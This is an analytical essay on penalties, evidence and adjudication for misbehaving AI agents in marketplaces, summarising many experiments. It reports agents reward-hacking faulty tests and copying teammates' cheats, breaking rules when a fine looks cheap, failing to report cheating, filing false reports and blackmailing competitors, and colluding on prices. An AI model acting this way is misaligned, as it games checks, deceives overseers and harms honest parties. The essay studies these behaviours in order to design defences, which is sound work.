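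Models that reason at length before they answer often cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. A medium-effort version of o3-mini always chose that group but contributed only 11 tokens. Letting group members punish free-riders therefore didn't make every model generous. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

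This experiment can't show whether the possibility of punishment caused cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups. Cooperative models may have preferred the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave the agents new names every round, so no agent could recognise a repeat offender and punish it more severely.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had groups of four agents play a ten-round contribution game with and without punishment. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the last round rose from about 3 tokens to 15. The agents' contributions fell slightly at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

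One possible reason is that the agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Only agents running the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. But these patterns were unstable, and the software counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

The agents also barely responded to earlier rounds of a game, so punishment couldn't teach them much. Without punishment, people gave less as they saw others holding back, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also had less room to improve, since they still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round without punishment. Teo used only small models from the Qwen 2.5 family, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the result may be weak evidence about the agents that operators use today.

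### When a penalty is only a sentence in the prompt

Some experiments describe a penalty to the agent without imposing it. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 people with different ages, incomes and backgrounds. Each simulated person got one opportunity to commit a crime, such as stealing from a luxury shop. The prompt also described how severely society punished the crime, from no consequences to extremely severe ones.

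Simulated crime rose sharply under prompts stating that people rarely got into trouble, and fell as the threatened punishment increased. In the detailed results for one country, which were produced with Qwen2.5-72B, no simulated person committed any of the three crimes once serious consequences were likely. This shows that models can reproduce how people are supposed to respond to punishment, but not that an agent will change its own behaviour when it has just lost part of its bond.

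In a second experiment in the paper, which is closer to a market, one agent ran a company and tried to maximise its profit, while three others played its workers. When new laws closed a loophole, for example by raising fines, the company recalculated its risks and switched to a form of exploitation that the law didn't yet cover. The workers' welfare score was still higher with developing laws than with none (67.5 compared with 58.8). The fines therefore affected the company's behaviour, but partly by shifting it to other kinds of misconduct.

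Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that mentioning a fine can make agents less obedient. They had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to pay attention to cost and delivery time. A new regulation required certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for an order that an uncertified one would fill for $2,800, with better quality and faster delivery.

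When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the twelve models complied every time. After the experimenters added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. It fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4 31B.

The assistants that switched had calculated correctly, since breaking the rule saved a certain $2,400 and risked only an unlikely fine of the same amount. It is less clear why they had obeyed when the prompt mentioned no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could pay for rather than a breach of an obligation.

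Starting a sanction ladder with a small fine could therefore backfire with AI agents. In Castellón, fines of a few pennies reminded farmers that somebody was watching, but an agent may treat a five-dollar fine as the price of fabricating a file. The experiment doesn't prove that the fine was to blame, though, because agents learned from the same sentence that audits were rare. They might have complied more if a small fine had been certain.

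Some models also weighed costs inconsistently. In another version of the prompt, certified suppliers weren't mandatory, but audits were likely and the fine was $7,200. Breaking the rule then cost more than it saved, yet Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier only 18% of the time. It seems to have responded more to the permissive wording than to the financial cost.

### What other agents learn from an offence

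A village punishes an offender partly to show everyone else that the rules still hold. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what agents learn when they see a teammate cheat. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could pass only by writing code designed to fool the test, which its instructions forbade. Cheating an automatic check like this is called reward hacking.

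When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Marking the cheat as a failure reduced copying, but many agents still cheated. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated.

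Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents that see a cheat accepted learn that the team tolerates cheating, and agents that see any cheat learn how to do it. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still copy the method. A public registry of violations could therefore teach other sellers how to fabricate port calls if its notices give too much detail. Notices that name only the seller and the broken rule would avoid this problem.

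Vaid tested warnings but not sanctions, since agents faced no penalty when the record marked their cheat as rejected. The warnings came from honest teammates and named the faulty test and the rule. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody posted a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But a warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated. In a marketplace, a warning to other sellers may come too late if buyers' software has already been paying for fabricated files for months.

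Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats much more often than GPT-5.5 did in another study, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments gave their agents very different reasons to care about a penalty.

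| Experiment | What the agent was supposed to want | What it knew about penalties | Effect of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Long-run profit | Its status, past fines and how to recover, updated every round | Much less collusion |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor | Conflict | The rules and its own sanctions | None visible |
| Ng and Shen, ladder | Its own points | Warnings from the regulator | No visible gain before the cheating programs arrived |
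| Teo | Nothing in particular | That players could punish one another | Slightly lower contributions |
| Wang and colleagues, single decisions | Whatever the person it played would want | How severely society punished the crime | Less crime |
| Okamoto and colleagues, small fine | Low cost and fast delivery | One sentence on the audit and fine | Less compliance in seven of twelve models |

The agents' goals probably explain most of the contrast between the colluding firms and Anchor. The firms were instructed to maximise profit, which a fine directly reduced, whereas Anchor's instructions gave it no reason to avoid sanctions. An agent that earns money for its operator will usually be more like the firms. But if it is instructed only to complete as many orders as possible, it won't respond to a fine that it never learns about or that doesn't affect how many orders it completes.

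An agent's memory of past violations and penalties also matters. The colluding firms kept notes, and every new prompt repeated their penalties. The purchasing assistants had no past violations to learn from. Vaid shows that a restart can easily erase what an agent has learned. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%. An agent would presumably also forget a penalty after a restart unless the operator or the marketplace included it in the new copy's prompt.

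The information available to an agent also affects how it responds. The firms received notices stating what they had to change, while Teo's agents were often punished for contributing generously, which would make it hard for any player to learn the intended rule.

None of these experiments included an operator who could respond to a sanction by rewriting the agent's instructions, switching models or starting again under a new name. The company in *Law in Silico* comes closest, because it could change its whole strategy, and it used that freedom to find new loopholes. With Anchor, an operator could have greatly improved the agent's behavior by deleting the instruction to seek conflict. A fine would have given the operator a reason to do so, even though the same fine did not deter the agent.

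The sanctioned agents couldn't escape their records either. A colluding firm that had lost its entire profit for a round stayed in the market under the same name and faced the same fine the next time. In a permissionless market, its operator could have registered a new firm and started again at the warning stage. The fall in severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% therefore shows how much graduated sanctions can reduce collusion when firms can't change identities.

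### Does it help to increase penalties gradually?

None of these experiments separates the effect of graduated penalties from the effect of punishment in general. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared their ladder to having no rules and to a written prohibition, but not to a flat fine. They tried different fines and credits while choosing the ladder's settings but don't report the results. Ng and Shen compared a ladder to a court and to private punishment, but the three systems also differed in who detected offences, who paid for enforcement and how large the penalties were.

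The studies in the town varied how often reports led to a sanction but did not describe any increase in sanctions for repeat offenders. Wang and colleagues varied the severity of penalties, as did Okamoto and colleagues, but both used single-decision experiments, so no agent had a previous offence that could raise its penalty.

The colluding firms received 303 warnings and 427 fines. If warnings, the mildest sanction, had usually been enough, there would have been far fewer fines than warnings, so most markets apparently needed financial penalties. The warnings may still have made the later fines more effective by showing firms which behaviour to change.

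A direct test of graduated fines would keep the agents, the detection program and the notices the same and change only the schedule of fines. Some firms would pay 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit for their first three violations. A second group would pay 70% each time, and a third would pay 100%, 75% and 35%. If profits are similar from round to round, all three groups would lose about the same amount after three violations, so any difference in behaviour should come from the schedule.

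Such a test should also include honest firms that sometimes set off the detector by accident. One of the main reasons for a mild first penalty is to avoid punishing these firms harshly, and an experiment that measures only the remaining collusion would not show this benefit.

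## Who decides that an agent has misbehaved, and how is that power abused?

In the experiment with colluding firms, a program could see everything both firms produced, so a violation was whatever the program detected. A marketplace first has to find out what happened, and the agents that supply the evidence often compete with the accused. Whoever decides can sanction an innocent agent or let a guilty one go.

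### Where the evidence comes from

Other agents are often the first to notice misconduct, but whether they report it depends heavily on the model they run on. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of agents coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In some teams, a scripted teammate admitted in the team chat that it had cheated. Agents running on two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87–97% of their final reports to the user. Agents running on the other five models did so in 0–20%, although those on one of the five never opened the chat and so couldn't have known. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat barely changed the overall reporting rate (31% with the auditor, 29% without). A market that relies on peer reports would mostly catch sellers whose customers use models that tend to report misconduct.

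Automated monitors can check every transaction for very little money, but they only find problems that a program can recognise, such as a missing file or a port call that contradicts another database.

Signed transaction records show who sent what, and when. In Study 3 of the town simulation by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. But crime did not clearly drop in a version of the town where software signed every action and nobody used the record.

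A record can also come from only one party to a dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that tries to book a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate but doesn't mention tax. If the final bill exceeds the budget, the only record of what the page displayed is the agent's own.

Human reviewers can judge things the other sources can't, such as whether a description was misleading. But they are slow, and a few minutes of their time costs more than most agent purchases.

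### When most of the accused are innocent

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used a language model to judge whether simulated marketing agents had broken advertising rules. They compared its verdicts on 896 agents with those of a more capable model. If the stronger model was right, the judge caught 258 of 341 violators (76%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 555 innocent agents (3%). On the same assumption, 94% of the flagged agents were guilty, though that share would be lower in a population where violators made up less than the 38% found here.

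The same judge would do much worse in a market where violations are rare. The table applies its error rates to 10,000 agents.

| Share of agents that break the rules | Guilty agents flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 2,875 | 190 | 6% |
| 10% | 757 | 276 | 27% |
| 1% | 76 | 303 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 306 | 98% |

If 1% of agents were violators and the market excluded every agent the judge flagged, it would exclude four innocent agents for each guilty one and still miss 24 violators. The judge's error rate was even higher for chatbot agents, where it wrongly flagged 18% of the innocent ones. At that rate, it would flag about 1,750 innocent agents.

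Repeated checks help a lot if their errors are independent. If 1% of agents are violators, an agent flagged once has a 20% chance of being guilty. A second flag raises this to 86%, and a third to 99%. But if the market checks each agent only three times and requires three flags, it catches only 43% of violators.

Judges that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them is weaker than it looks. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, apply a standard formula for this. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, a panel of *n* judges is worth only

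*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no panel of any size is worth more than two.

Sun and colleagues also had language models judge 120 answers that people had already rated, 72 of them as poor. Majority panels of one, three, five and seven models typically approved 44 or 45 of the poor answers, so larger panels were no better. Correlated errors may not fully explain this, because five of the models each approved more than half of the poor answers on their own. The voting rule mattered more than the panel's size. A panel of two models that had to agree approved 17 poor answers. Adding a third model reduced this to 13 if all three had to agree, but raised it to 34 if a majority was enough. Requiring all the models to agree also led to more good answers being rejected.

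### False reports as a weapon

These errors are honest mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt also studied what happens when agents lie about their competitors. They simulated three competitive environments:

- In a marketing contest, 16 to 64 agents advertised products, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked.
- In a chatbot contest, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
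- In a fishery, 4 to 20 agents caught fish from a shared lake. The fish grew back, but overfishing could end the fishery for everyone.

Each environment had rules based on real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, and agents could report each other for breaking them. Half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers told some bad agents to win at all costs, and in some cases also hinted or explicitly said that they should get rivals removed. For the others, the researchers trained a model on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with markets or reporting.

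At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent permanently. In the marketing and chatbot contests, the specially trained bad agents filed far more false reports than the good ones, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. One bad agent said it would report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that these agents were also acting out of self-interest, since removing an agent that overfishes leaves more for the rest, whereas a marketing agent gains from removing any competitor. Our data seller's market is more like the marketing contest, because every seller of port records would gain if an honest rival disappeared. Agents told to win at all costs reported so indiscriminately in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

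### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

1. Naive removes every reported agent.
2. Checked has a small language model examine the reported agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. A false report costs the reporter nothing.
3. Backfire adds a penalty for reporters. If the check rejects a report, the agent that filed it is out.
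4. RepVote gives every agent a credibility score. It adds up the scores of the agents that report a target and runs the check only when the total reaches a threshold. Valid reports raise the reporter's score and false ones lower it.
5. EscRepVote works like RepVote, but each new false report counts more heavily than the last.

The credibility score in the last two is

*(2 + v) / (3 + v + c)*,

where *v* is the number of valid reports an agent has filed and *c* is the charge for its false ones. A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. In RepVote, every false report adds 1 to the charge. In EscRepVote, the first adds *k*, the second 2*k* and the third 3*k*. With *k* = 3, the total charge is 3, then 9, then 18. The scores of an agent with no valid reports then develop as follows:

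| False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The threshold for a check is also 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, it takes two reports if the reporting agents have each made one false report before, or seven if they have each made three.

An agent can repair its score with valid reports, but with escalation, each false report takes more valid ones to offset than the last. One false report takes six valid reports to offset, two take 18 and three take 36. This makes it harder for an agent to hide false reports among valid ones. An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote without falling below its starting score, but only nine under EscRepVote.

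Only the penalties to a reporter's credibility escalate here. Violators are always removed, even for a first offence, and an agent that files false reports under EscRepVote loses influence but stays in the market. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test warnings or temporary suspensions. Their results therefore support escalating penalties for misusing reports, but they are not evidence for graduated sanctions against the misconduct being reported.

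The researchers tested each mechanism in 12 settings, pairing each of the three environments with each of four kinds of bad agent. They scored it by how well it removed violators while sparing innocent agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random.

| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
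| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 1 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 1 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 3 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 7 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never did badly. Backfire came first more often. It did best when bad agents had been told to abuse reports, because every rejected report removed the agent that filed it. But it removed good agents that had made an honest mistake, and in one setting it did worse than chance. EscRepVote is safer for a market whose operators don't know what kind of cheats to expect.

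In an open market, unlike in these simulations, a removed or discredited agent could return under a new name and would start again with a credibility of 2/3. An operator with 100 identities could therefore file 100 false reports at full weight against one honest rival. If each check had a 3% chance of wrongly convicting the rival, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one conviction would be 95%. New identities should probably have no say in sanctions until they have done some real business.

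Escalation also hurts honest agents that report a lot. If 5% of an agent's reports are honest mistakes, its score falls below the starting level soon after its hundredth report. Harré's counter has the same flaw. Counting false reports as a share of all reports would fix it, but would let some lies through.

### When the host cheats

All five mechanisms assume that the company running the market is honest. In Study 4, Hyland-Wood and colleagues dropped this assumption and divided the ten agents in the same simulated town among three organisations. One organisation, which I call the host, had four agents, including the persistent offender Anchor.

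In the central version of the town, the host ran the software that blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In some runs it was honest. In others, it cheated in three ways:

- It let its own agents commit crimes.
- It deleted those crimes from the log.
- Every four game hours, it had one of its agents falsely accuse an agent of another organisation.

In the shared version, every organisation checked each action for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it. A report counted as proven only if every organisation except the accused's found the crime in the record.

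| Version | Crimes by the host's agents | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central, honest host | 0 | None filed |
| Central, cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Shared, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

Each row covers five runs. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The cheating host received 42 genuine complaints, 15 of them from its own agents, and upheld none.

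The researchers scripted the cheating and expected the resulting figures for crimes and false reports. The victims' reaction was less predictable. The agents of the two honest organisations didn't give up on the cheating host. They filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and they never proposed to remove any of its agents. Operators therefore shouldn't count on their agents to notice a biased judge.

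The shared version needs at least one honest organisation besides the cheating one. If two of the three had conspired, they could have convicted an innocent agent belonging to the third. Because all the others must agree, each organisation also has a veto that it could use to block a competitor's legitimate sales, though the cheating organisation in Study 4 never tried this.

### What a signed record cannot settle

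Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect whether a permitted message misleads the agent that reads it. In our market, a shared record could prove that the data seller delivered a particular file at noon. It couldn't show whether the port calls in the file were real or whether the phrase "official port records" on the seller's card was misleading, even if a hundred honest organisations held identical copies.

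Recording an evaluator's approval doesn't solve this. Sun and colleagues point out that ERC-8183 can produce the same approval record for good and bad work, because the contract doesn't require evidence of quality. They tested its escrow on simple tasks in which an agent had to compute a document's digital fingerprint, including cases where the evaluator made the wrong decision or none at all.

| Who decides on payment | Wrong results paid | Correct results paid |
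|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, freely | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the seller can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

These numbers show what the contract permits, not how often evaluators misbehave. They also show that protecting sellers takes a separate step, because an accurate check doesn't help an honest seller if nobody runs it. But a program can run the check only for tasks with a definite right answer.

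For other tasks, the evaluator has nearly unlimited power. According to the security section of the standard by Crapis and colleagues, a malicious evaluator can approve or reject jobs arbitrarily. CryptoSlate reported that the standard's core has no procedure for disputes. Xiong and colleagues found that jobs don't need an evaluator in a version already in use.

A bond can make evaluators harder to bribe. Sun and colleagues calculate that each evaluator's bond must exceed

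*g / (t × q)*,

where *g* is what the briber gains, *t* is the number of evaluators who must approve, and *q* is the probability that a false approval costs an evaluator the bond. If a theft would bring in $6,000, three evaluators must approve and the market punishes half of all false approvals, each needs a bond of more than $4,000. For work that depends on judgment, *q* may be close to zero because nobody can prove that an approval was dishonest, and then no affordable bond is large enough. Punishing only false approvals would also give evaluators a reason to reject anything doubtful, at the expense of honest sellers.

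### How much proof each rung needs

Mistakes become more expensive higher up the ladder, so the market should demand more proof there. If a sanction would cost an innocent agent *L* and prevent harm worth *H* when the agent is guilty, it does more good than harm only if the probability of guilt is above

*L / (L + H).*

Suppose excluding the data seller would cost it $2,000 if it were honest and save buyers $400 if it were dishonest. The market should then be at least 83% sure the seller is dishonest before excluding it. But holding back a $40 payment for a week costs an honest seller perhaps ten cents, so even a faint suspicion justifies it.

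For the judge described earlier, in a market with 1% violators, this suggests different standards for each rung:

- A single flag leaves an 80% chance of innocence. It can justify a warning that asks the seller for an explanation, but the warning shouldn't count towards later penalties until someone has confirmed the violation.
- Forfeiting part of a bond should require proof about a particular delivery, such as a port authority's log that contradicts the file. The market can keep the money in escrow until the time for an appeal has passed.
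- A role ban should require several proven violations in that role, preferably reported by buyers with no connection to each other. An agent that holds client funds is an exception, and the market should suspend it while it investigates.
- Permanent exclusion should require independent evidence and a human decision, since two flags from the same model may be the same mistake twice.

The market also has to decide who must provide the proof. The buyer can't see how the seller works, and the seller can't prove that it has never invented anything. A reasonable compromise is that once the buyer gives a specific reason for doubt, the seller must name its source for the disputed port call, which is easy for a seller with real records. The market should then check the source itself. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) likewise argues that verdicts should rest on evidence from outside the provider's own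 report, such as hidden tests or later audits.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an agent has misbehaved. In the forum discussion of ERC-8183, the standard by Crapis and colleagues, a participant pointed to an evaluator that had approved a job despite rating its own confidence as insufficient, and suggested letting evaluators abstain. The rule for undecided cases then determines who loses. ERC-8183 refunds the buyer after a missed deadline, so an honest seller goes unpaid. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes the opposite default, in which the market assumes the work was good unless the buyer formally challenges it.

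### Retaliation against reporters

Agents that report offences may face retaliation. In Study 2 of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, including 25 in a single run. The simulations by Ye and Steinhardt also produced a few cases of blackmail, in which bad agents threatened to report competitors that did not cooperate. A seller in a real market could retaliate with a false counter-report, a bad review or a refusal to trade.

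The simplest way to protect reporters is to hide their names from the accused but not from the market. The market can then still score reporters' credibility. In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, agents never learned directly who had reported them. A seller with only three customers could still guess, so the market might wait for several reports before contacting the seller.

Keeping an accuser's name secret makes it harder for the accused to defend itself. An honest seller that knew its accuser's name could point out that the two compete for the same customers. If the market withholds the name, it has to look for such conflicts itself. Ye and Steinhardt suggest considering whether the two compete when weighing a report. Where software can block misconduct in advance, nobody has to report it, so the problem doesn't arise.

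### Appeals

An appeal gives innocent agents another chance to clear themselves, if they can afford it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that a seller deposit a bond before starting work and that a buyer who challenges the result deposit a matching one. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. Errors discovered after the deadline still lower the seller's reputation.

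The matching bond deters frivolous challenges, but it can also deter justified ones. If a buyer must risk $600 to recover $40 for a fabricated file, the challenge is worth making only if the buyer has at least a 94% chance of winning. The buyer's bond should therefore depend on the amount in dispute rather than the seller's bond.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical appeal over a €340,000 payment. An agent had blocked the payment because of an old news report, which the recipient said was out of date. Three human reviewers had 72 hours to decide and could read a record of the agent's reasoning. Such a review is sensible for €340,000, but it would cost far more than any penalty for a forty-dollar file.

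Large online shops already limit appeals for this reason. A platform worker interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) said that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about three dollars) are basically approved directly. Software handles most of the remaining claims and passes the risky ones to people. Merchants who appeal have a chance only in high-value cases. This costs the platform little, but a dishonest buyer can make many claims that are each too small for the merchant to fight.

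Random audits would help. If human reviewers examined a random 100 of the 379 agents flagged in the earlier example, they would find about 80 innocent. The market could then cancel every sanction that rested on a single flag, including those against agents that never appealed.

### The marketplace owner as judge

The owner of a marketplace is rarely neutral. Suppose it takes 5% of every sale and keeps the bonds it confiscates. If it excludes a seller with monthly sales of $10,000, it loses $500 a month. If it convicts a newcomer with a $600 bond and hardly any sales, it gains more from the bond than it loses in fees. The owner therefore has a reason to be lenient with large sellers and harsh with newcomers, even if it never consciously cheats. If it also sells port records itself, it gains directly from excluding our data seller.

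Central adjudication still has advantages. A single company can decide quickly and apply the same standard to everyone. It may be able to use payment details and customer accounts to tell which identities belong together, without publishing them. A seller with a grievance also knows whom to sue. In Study 4, an honest central host prevented crime as well as the shared record did, without giving every organisation a copy of every transaction. In our market, those copies would expose the grain trader's purchases to competitors.

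The case for shared adjudication is that participants can't tell an honest host from a dishonest one. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Each vote is weighted by the tokens behind it, so nobody gains influence by opening more accounts. But this also lets a wealthy holder cast a large vote on an outcome they have bet on. Voters can look up who won an election, but few would bother to find out whether a particular ship docked in Odesa in March. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) suggests using language models to assist such votes. The models were poor at predicting which questions would lead to disputes, but they judged existing disputes reliably and consistently.

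Agent markets will have to build most of their dispute procedures themselves. *RAILS* (2026) points out that sales between autonomous agents have no equivalent of the chargebacks that protect people who pay by card. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) compared the tasks in online trade with public agent protocols and found no direct counterpart for handling evidence in disputes.

Combining the two seems better than using either alone. The company could make the first decision, while other participants hold digital fingerprints of its log entries so that it can't delete any unnoticed. An outside panel could hear appeals against expensive sanctions, and confiscated bonds could go to the victims instead of the company. The company's decision would still be final in most small cases, because an appeal costs more than the penalty, so someone else should choose which of those cases to audit.

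## What should each step of the ladder do when the offender is an AI agent?

Once a market has good evidence that the data seller invented its port calls, it has to choose a response. A human trader who gets a fine or a ban learns that the conduct was wrong, loses money, and can't repeat the offence for a while. With an AI agent, a sanction may have one of these effects without the others. A rate limit can restrain an agent that never finds out about it, and a fine can cost the operator money without changing how the agent behaves. The ladder's designer therefore has to decide which effects each step should have.

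### A ladder for agents that forget

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the most detailed ladder yet designed for AI agents. It governs a shared knowledge base, where agents propose entries, review one another's work and dispute entries they think are wrong. An agent that breaks the rules gets a warning, then a limit on how often it can contribute, then a suspension of some privileges, and finally a ban. Violations add up only if they fall within the same window, which was 50 rounds in Johnson's simulation. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count for far more than bad content.

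Johnson starts from the fact that many agents are stateless, meaning they remember nothing from one session to the next. An agent sanctioned in one session may not know about it in the next, so the system has to enforce the restriction. The rising penalties can deter attentive operators and agents that have a memory. For the rest, they serve as containment. A rate limit slows harmful contributions, which agents can otherwise produce at almost no cost, and a suspension stops them.

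Agents and operators can look up their status and the rules through a machine-readable interface, and Johnson doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse. The system notifies the operator only at the higher steps. In a marketplace this seems too late, since the operator is the one who can fix the agent and sending a message takes almost no effort.

Johnson also wants to treat broken agents differently from hostile ones. Random errors, such as duplicate submissions or garbled formats, suggest a malfunction, while errors that consistently favour bad entries suggest intent. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes carry less weight and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but its violation count doesn't rise. The operator can also start a quarantine by reporting a fault. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves to the normal ladder.

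A market could use such a quarantine, but Johnson's test might misjudge the data seller. A language model that fills gaps with plausible port calls errs consistently without anyone intending it, while an operator who pads files on purpose can scatter the invented records at random. An operator could also report a fault every time buyers catch a fabrication. A time limit on each quarantine doesn't prevent this, so a market should limit the number of quarantines per operator, perhaps to one a year.

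A more basic gap for our purposes is that the protocol checks how agents behave rather than whether their entries are true. Johnson acknowledges that it can't detect an agent that follows every procedure but contributes invented facts, as the data seller does.

Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 simple programs of seven types, including honest reviewers, broken agents, and agents that build trust and then exploit it. In 30 runs of each of two scenarios, no agent collected enough violations to trigger even the lowest sanction, and switching sanctions off changed none of the results. The results still list 3.3% of honest and broken agents in one scenario, and 6.8% in the other, as having received at least a second-level sanction, but these figures can't describe real sanctions.

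Johnson says the ladder remains untested. The reputation system may have taken away bad agents' influence before they reached the ladder, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. Even with stricter thresholds, the simulation would mostly have tested containment, because no penalty can deter a program that isn't written to respond to one.

### What a market can take away

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) divides sanctions for collusion into three groups, which also fit other offences.

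- Reward sanctions lower the score that an agent learns to maximise, or make a language model redo a forbidden answer.
- Capability sanctions remove tools, shared memory or channels of communication.
- Participation sanctions restrict whom an agent can deal with. They range from "soft exclusion", which keeps the agent in small or closely watched deals, to removal for a fixed period and permanent debarment.

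The evidence cited for reward sanctions comes from an experiment by Chica and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to collude. Collusion nearly disappeared once the experimenters added a large enough penalty to the reward formula the programs learned from. A marketplace can't do this to somebody else's agent, because the operator controls the training. The marketplace can take money, but only the operator can make sure that the loss affects what the agent does next.

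Capability sanctions have a similar limit. The market can deny the data seller access to its escrow contract and review registry, but it can't remove tools from the operator's own computers. Participation sanctions are the only ones a market can impose entirely by itself.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that societies of agents need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, not just more punishment. It recommends experiments that vary the enforcement system and the ways to repair cooperation as well as the model.

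In our market, the operator would learn from an interpretable sanction which delivery broke which rule and what would have been acceptable. Reversibility is the hardest of the four to achieve. The market can cancel a warning or lift a limit within seconds, but it can't return a forfeited bond that it has already paid to a buyer, or bring back customers who left during a wrongful suspension.

### From warning to exclusion

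| Step | Who has to receive it | What it mainly does | What it has to attach to | How it should end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The operator, and each new copy of the agent | Informs; deters only through later steps | An address that somebody reads | After enough clean, checked sales |
| Rate limit | The market's software | Contains | All of the operator's identities | Gradually, as checked deliveries turn out clean |
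| Partial forfeiture | Whoever deposited the money | Deters and compensates | Money | When the operator has restored the bond and corrected the fault |
| Role ban | The market's software and the operator | Contains | The operator, including as a subcontractor | After tests in that role |
| Suspension | The market's software and the operator | Contains; deters through lost income | The operator | On repair or on a fixed date |
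| Permanent exclusion | The operator and future buyers | Contains; deters if returning is expensive | A legal identity or a credential limited to one per person | Through an appeal or a late review |

A **warning** has to reach the operator as well as the agent. The market should require the operator to answer within, say, two days, and hold back new orders until the operator explains what it changed. An honest operator loses little under this rule, and an agent that nobody looks after stops selling.

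The market can also attach an open warning to each order it passes on, so that even a copy of the agent without a memory sees it. The colluding firms in the earlier experiment received their status this way every round. The market needs to sign its warnings digitally, because a cheat could otherwise use fake ones to get sellers to switch to a new payment address.

A **rate limit** is most useful while the facts are still unclear. If a seller delivers 50 files a week and invents one in five, limiting it to five files a week reduces the expected number of invented files from ten to one, while an innocent seller can still keep its regular customers. The limit should cap the value of orders rather than their number, since a thousand five-cent queries put less money at risk than two forty-dollar files. It should rise with clean deliveries rather than with time, because a month without sales provides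 no evidence that the seller is reliable.

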